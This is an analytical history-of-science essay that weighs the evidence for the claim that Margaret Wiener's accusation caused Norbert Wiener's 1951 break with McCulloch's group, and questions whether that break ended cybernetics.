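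Krantz probably overstates what the authors intended. Glanville found "wonderful portraiture" of an otherworldly professor in the book, and he and Davis came away sympathizing with Wiener. The objection is more convincing as a description of the impression the book can leave. Even Dyson, who admired the portrait, wrote that Margaret was "in some respects even crazier than Wiener". Glanville also heard "gentle mumblings of dissent" from colleagues who had known Wiener in the early days of cybernetics. He did not name them, but said that some disputed the book's account of the break with McCulloch.

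## How did they explain Wiener's break with the McCulloch group?

Conway and Siegelman argue that Wiener's wife, Margaret, caused the 1951 break by telling him a false story about the young men around McCulloch. Reviewers treated this as the book's main discovery. Dean wrote that the break had long puzzled historians of science and even some of Wiener's associates. Dyson called the break the event around which the rest of the biography revolves. The explanation is also a hard test of Conway and Siegelman's method, because it depends on what one man remembered hearing from another about a dinner in Mexico.

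### What was known before 2005

In 1951 Wiener had strong professional reasons to stay close to the group. Lettvin (1998) recounts in *Jerome Lettvin*, an autobiographical chapter, that late in 1950 Wiener had persuaded MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics to start studying the nervous system. McCulloch, Lettvin and the physiologist Pat Wall moved from Illinois to join Pitts there. They came as research staff without faculty posts, and McCulloch gave up a full professorship to come. In *Warren and Walter*, an essay about McCulloch and Pitts, Lettvin explains that McCulloch wanted to learn formal methods under Wiener's guidance and sharpen his ideas against Wiener's criticism.

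They were also friends. In the obituary *Jerome Y. Lettvin*, Andrew (2011), a British cyberneticist who worked with the group in the mid-1950s, describes a practical joke that Lettvin, Pitts and Wiener played together. They poked wires through the gaps in a locked glass case to set up a miniature picket line around a model factory. Wiener kept watch because he had the wit and status to detain passers-by. Lettvin said that Wiener "became the father he never had" to Pitts, who had run away from his own father.

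Then Wiener wrote to MIT from Mexico, breaking off all relations with McCulloch, Pitts and Lettvin. He gave them no reason, and mutual friends who raised the matter with him had no success.

Lettvin eventually heard an explanation and hinted at it in print. In his essay he blamed a "personal misunderstanding" that the Wiener family had manipulated into a violent rift. In the 1998 memoir he named his informant and said the story was shameful and that Wiener was as much a victim as the group, but he declined to tell it. Davis was therefore probably right that Conway and Siegelman were the first to print the story itself, though Lettvin's readers could already have known that the cause lay in Wiener's family.

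### Margaret's dislike of McCulloch

The explanation begins with Margaret's hostility to McCulloch. Reviewers of *Dark Hero* report several motives for it. Brown lists McCulloch's freewheeling life, liberal politics and drinking, along with Margaret's fear that his company would worsen Wiener's depression. Dean adds that Margaret thought McCulloch might threaten Wiener's prominence at MIT, and that she tried to stop the group from moving there. Dyson attributes her hostility to jealousy and a wish to have Wiener to herself. None of the reviewers names a witness to her attempt to block the move or cites a letter about it.

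People outside the family confirmed some of what Margaret Wiener is supposed to have disliked about McCulloch. In *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians*, Husbands and Holland (2012) report Andrew's memory of a 1958 visit to London that went badly because McCulloch was drinking. They also repeat a story about Donald MacKay, a British physicist from a strict Calvinist family, who had to look away from naked swimmers at McCulloch's farm. MacKay nevertheless remained a close friend of McCulloch's until McCulloch died. Margaret's husband was depressed, and she could have had honest worries about McCulloch. That makes her dislike easy to believe, but it is weak evidence that she deliberately lied.

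### The accusation

According to Dyson's summary, Wiener's wife, Margaret, told him at a dinner with some of his colleagues in Mexico that men from McCulloch's group had seduced their elder daughter, Barbara, when she was a teenager staying at McCulloch's house. Conway and Siegelman judge the accusation false.

Everything known about this conversation comes from Rosenblueth. Lettvin's memoir says the Wieners were staying at Rosenblueth's house, so Rosenblueth could have heard what Margaret said. Lettvin was not there. About ten years later, Rosenblueth told the story to him and others. Lettvin told it to Conway and Siegelman more than thirty-five years after that, when Rosenblueth was long dead. The others who heard it from Rosenblueth could confirm that he told it, but not that Margaret had made the accusation.

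Wiener, in thanking Margaret for taking down *Ex-Prodigy*, places the couple in Mexico in 1951, which gives the setting some support. But no reviewer mentions a letter from that time in which Margaret, Wiener or Rosenblueth refers to the accusation. Hope O'Neill's letter to The New York Review of Books defending her aunt does not discuss the dinner.

Dyson found the evidence against Margaret convincing, but he wrote that it would not convict a murderer and that Rosenblueth might conceivably have had "ulterior motives for concocting the story". He suggested no motive, and it is hard to think of a good one. By about 1961 the group had been estranged from Wiener for a decade, and Rosenblueth had little to gain by inventing a slander against his friend's wife. A more ordinary danger is that people simplified the story as they retold it. Lettvin's phrase "personal misunderstanding" suggests that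 Margaret may have twisted a real incident or remark, whereas Dean and Dyson describe something she made up. The difference affects how harshly one judges her, though Lettvin may only have been tactful.

Andrew warns that Lettvin's memory was faulty in places, and his example is awkward for *Dark Hero* because in it Lettvin wrongly attributed a colleague's conduct to a woman's influence. Lettvin had written that Andrew gave up experiments on frogs mainly because his future wife opposed vivisection. Andrew replied that he and his wife both valued animal experiments, provided that scientists did them humanely. That was a minor matter, though, and Lettvin might well have remembered the cause of a disaster in his own life more accurately.

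### Wiener's letter

Wiener's reaction is the best-supported part of the account because he put it in a letter, though descriptions of the letter differ. Dyson says Wiener wrote angrily to the president of MIT. Lettvin remembered a registered letter to Jerome Wiesner, who had helped bring the group to the Research Laboratory of Electronics and protected it there. Wiener may have written to both men, or Dyson may have confused them, since Wiesner became president of MIT twenty years later. The president in 1951 was James Killian, whom the American Institute of Physics lists among the correspondents in the Wiener papers, so any letter to him should be traceable.

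Lettvin also dated the break to 1952, in both the essay and the memoir. Conway and Siegelman's date of 1951 fits better with the Wieners' stay in Mexico. The break must have come after the 1951 cybernetics congress in Paris, where a photographer took a picture of Wiener and McCulloch with Ashby and the British neurologist Grey Walter.

According to Vallée, the break affected Wiener badly enough to bring on an attack of angina. This suggests that he was not simply looking for an excuse to drop colleagues he had tired of. But neither Dyson nor Lettvin says that he gave a reason in his letter, and Dean writes that he apparently gave no real explanation to anyone. The letter proves that he ended the friendship suddenly and completely, but it does not connect his decision to anything Margaret said.

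Dyson adds that McCulloch never learned the cause. If so, Lettvin must have kept it from him, because Lettvin heard Rosenblueth's story in about 1961, when he and McCulloch were still colleagues. Wiener lived until 1964 and McCulloch until 1969. Lettvin may have thought the truth would only cause more pain, or Dyson may have overstated McCulloch's ignorance. Letters between Lettvin and McCulloch from the 1960s might show which.

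### Was the accusation false?

Dyson says flatly that the story had no basis in fact, while Brown attributes that judgment to Lettvin, who suggested that Margaret had lied. Lettvin knew the people involved, but he was one of the young men under suspicion and so had an interest in denying it. Barbara, who could speak with more authority, cooperated with the biographers, but none of the reviewers quotes her on this point.

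The daughters' memories of their teenage years help explain why Conway and Siegelman disbelieved Margaret. If she had falsely accused both girls of sexual misconduct at home, a similar accusation about Barbara's stay with the McCullochs would fit her past behaviour. These memories are reasonable evidence of a habit, but they come from the same two witnesses as the rest of the case against her as a mother, so they do not independently confirm what happened in Mexico.

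On the evidence the reviewers report, the accusation was very probably false, and Margaret probably made it. Whether she planned it to destroy the collaboration is less certain. Brown's version is consistent with her being frightened and thinking she was protecting her husband.

### Earlier quarrels

The group had given Wiener other reasons for resentment. While Lettvin was a special student at MIT after the war, Pitts lost a manuscript that Wiener was working on, and Lettvin decided to take the blame. Lettvin was exhausted from taking five courses while working as a psychiatrist, and he had concluded that he would never be a true scientist. So he left for Chicago about a month before the end of term, and didn't consider it a sacrifice.

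This is probably the incident behind Vallée's remark that Pitts's negligence kept Wiener from being recognized for priority over Shannon. Glanville reports that Wiener already resented losing out to Bell over the gun predictor, so a lost manuscript that deprived him of priority would have been a serious grievance.

The loss of Pitts's manuscript cannot explain the break by itself, because Wiener helped bring the same men to MIT in 1950, at least three years later. The men also don't seem to have drifted apart intellectually. Lettvin recalls that between 1944 and 1951 Pitts moved away from logic and toward the kind of problem Wiener worked on. The collaboration was becoming closer when Wiener ended it, which makes a sudden personal cause more likely.

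Still, old injuries could have made Wiener quicker to believe the worst. Vallée describes complex relations between McCulloch and Wiener's family, involving both scientific and personal matters, and his version is more plausible than one in which a single sentence at dinner destroyed a perfectly happy partnership. It also partly explains why Wiener, as Dyson puts it, made no attempt to verify the accusation. The colleagues who told Glanville they disputed the book's account may have had another explanation, but he does not report one.

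### How later writers have used the story

Many writers have told the story since 2005, but their accounts should not be counted as separate sources. Andrew, for example, arrived at MIT after the break, stayed in Lettvin's house for much of his time there, and knew the people involved. Yet when he mentioned the rift in 2011, he simply referred readers to Conway and Siegelman.

The story has also become more definite. In *The Man Who Tried to Redeem the World with Logic*, a blog post recommending Amanda Gefter's article about Pitts, Aaronson says that Wiener disowned Pitts because Margaret "concocted a lie" about him and other men she hated. Dyson, Brown and Dean do not name Pitts or anyone else as the target of the accusation. Aaronson also leaves out Rosenblueth, so a reader would not know that the story depends on one man's word.

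Three historians have since published books on related subjects. Ronald Kline's *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015) is a history of cybernetics and the idea of an information age. Tara Abraham's *Rebel Genius* (2016; reviewed by Casper, 2017) is about McCulloch's scientific life, and Leone Montagnini's *Harmonies of Disorder* (2017; reviewed by Satzer, 2017) is about Wiener. A historian who cites *Dark Hero* for the accusation adds an informed opinion but no new evidence. Independent support would have to come from a 1951 letter or from a witness who did not get the story from Rosenblueth or Lettvin.

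### Did the break end cybernetics?

In Brown's summary, Conway and Siegelman also claim that Wiener's actions were the "death knell for cybernetics as a unified field of study", because McCulloch and his team were devastated and stopped developing his ideas. Brown accepts this claim and finds the argument about Margaret's role compelling.

The group kept working after the break. The New York conferences on cybernetics continued until 1953. At the 1952 meeting Ashby presented his homeostat, a machine that adapted to disturbances by regaining its balance, and Pitts, Wiesner and Bigelow questioned him closely about it. In 1955 the group published a study of how signals spread and block one another in the spinal cord. In 1959 it published its best-known paper, "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain", which was the first to demonstrate cells in the visual system that detect particular features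 of a scene.

Lettvin says that from 1952 McCulloch lost interest in continuous processes, the kind that Wiener's mathematics described, and concentrated on finding a new logic. But Lettvin also says that McCulloch was already bored with the laboratory by 1948 and had begun looking for that logic before the move to MIT. Losing Wiener probably sped up a change that had already begun.

The dates are also a problem for the larger claim. A review of Kline's book, *Information, cybernetics and the second industrial revolution*, places the "cybernetics craze" in the 1950s and the decline in the 1960s, so cybernetics was most fashionable in the years after the supposed death knell. Another review of Kline, *A Coming of (Information) Age Story* in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a field that suffered from being too many things at once, among them a theory of automation, a philosophy and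 a fad. Such a field would have been hard to hold together even if Wiener and McCulloch had stayed friends.

Dyson offers a technical explanation for why engineers forgot cybernetics, and it doesn't depend on what happened in Mexico. Wiener wrote mainly about analog processes, which vary continuously like a voltage, while Shannon's theory dealt with digital messages made of separate symbols. Engineers found Shannon's theory clearer and easier to apply. As digital computers replaced analog ones over the next ten years, information theory became part of their basic training.

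Glanville calls the book's account of the decline of cybernetics "too simple and too unitary". He is answering a broader version of it than Brown's, in which Wiener's suspicion of government and business deprived the subject of support. Glanville argues that many proponents of cybernetics also neglected it. Following the cyberneticist Stuart Umpleby, he also blames the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, which restricted the Defense Department to research with a direct military purpose. Cybernetics had relied heavily on military money. Lettvin's first laboratory, for example, started with $5,000 from the Office of Naval Research. The amendment came too late to have started the decline, but it could have made recovery much harder. Glanville believes that the subject survived as second-order cybernetics, which includes the observer in the system under study.

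The break hurt Pitts most. He had been studying large networks of randomly connected elements and had shown that, under a few loose conditions, a pattern of signals entering at one edge would produce a related pattern at another. In 1951 he wanted Lettvin to test this on a slab of living brain tissue by stimulating one side, recording from the other, and comparing the two signals to measure how the cells were connected. Lettvin thought the experiment technically difficult and the calculations a nightmare, so it might have failed even with Wiener's help. Pitts kept working in the laboratory for some years but gradually lost interest in everything, and he destroyed all his work under Wiener.
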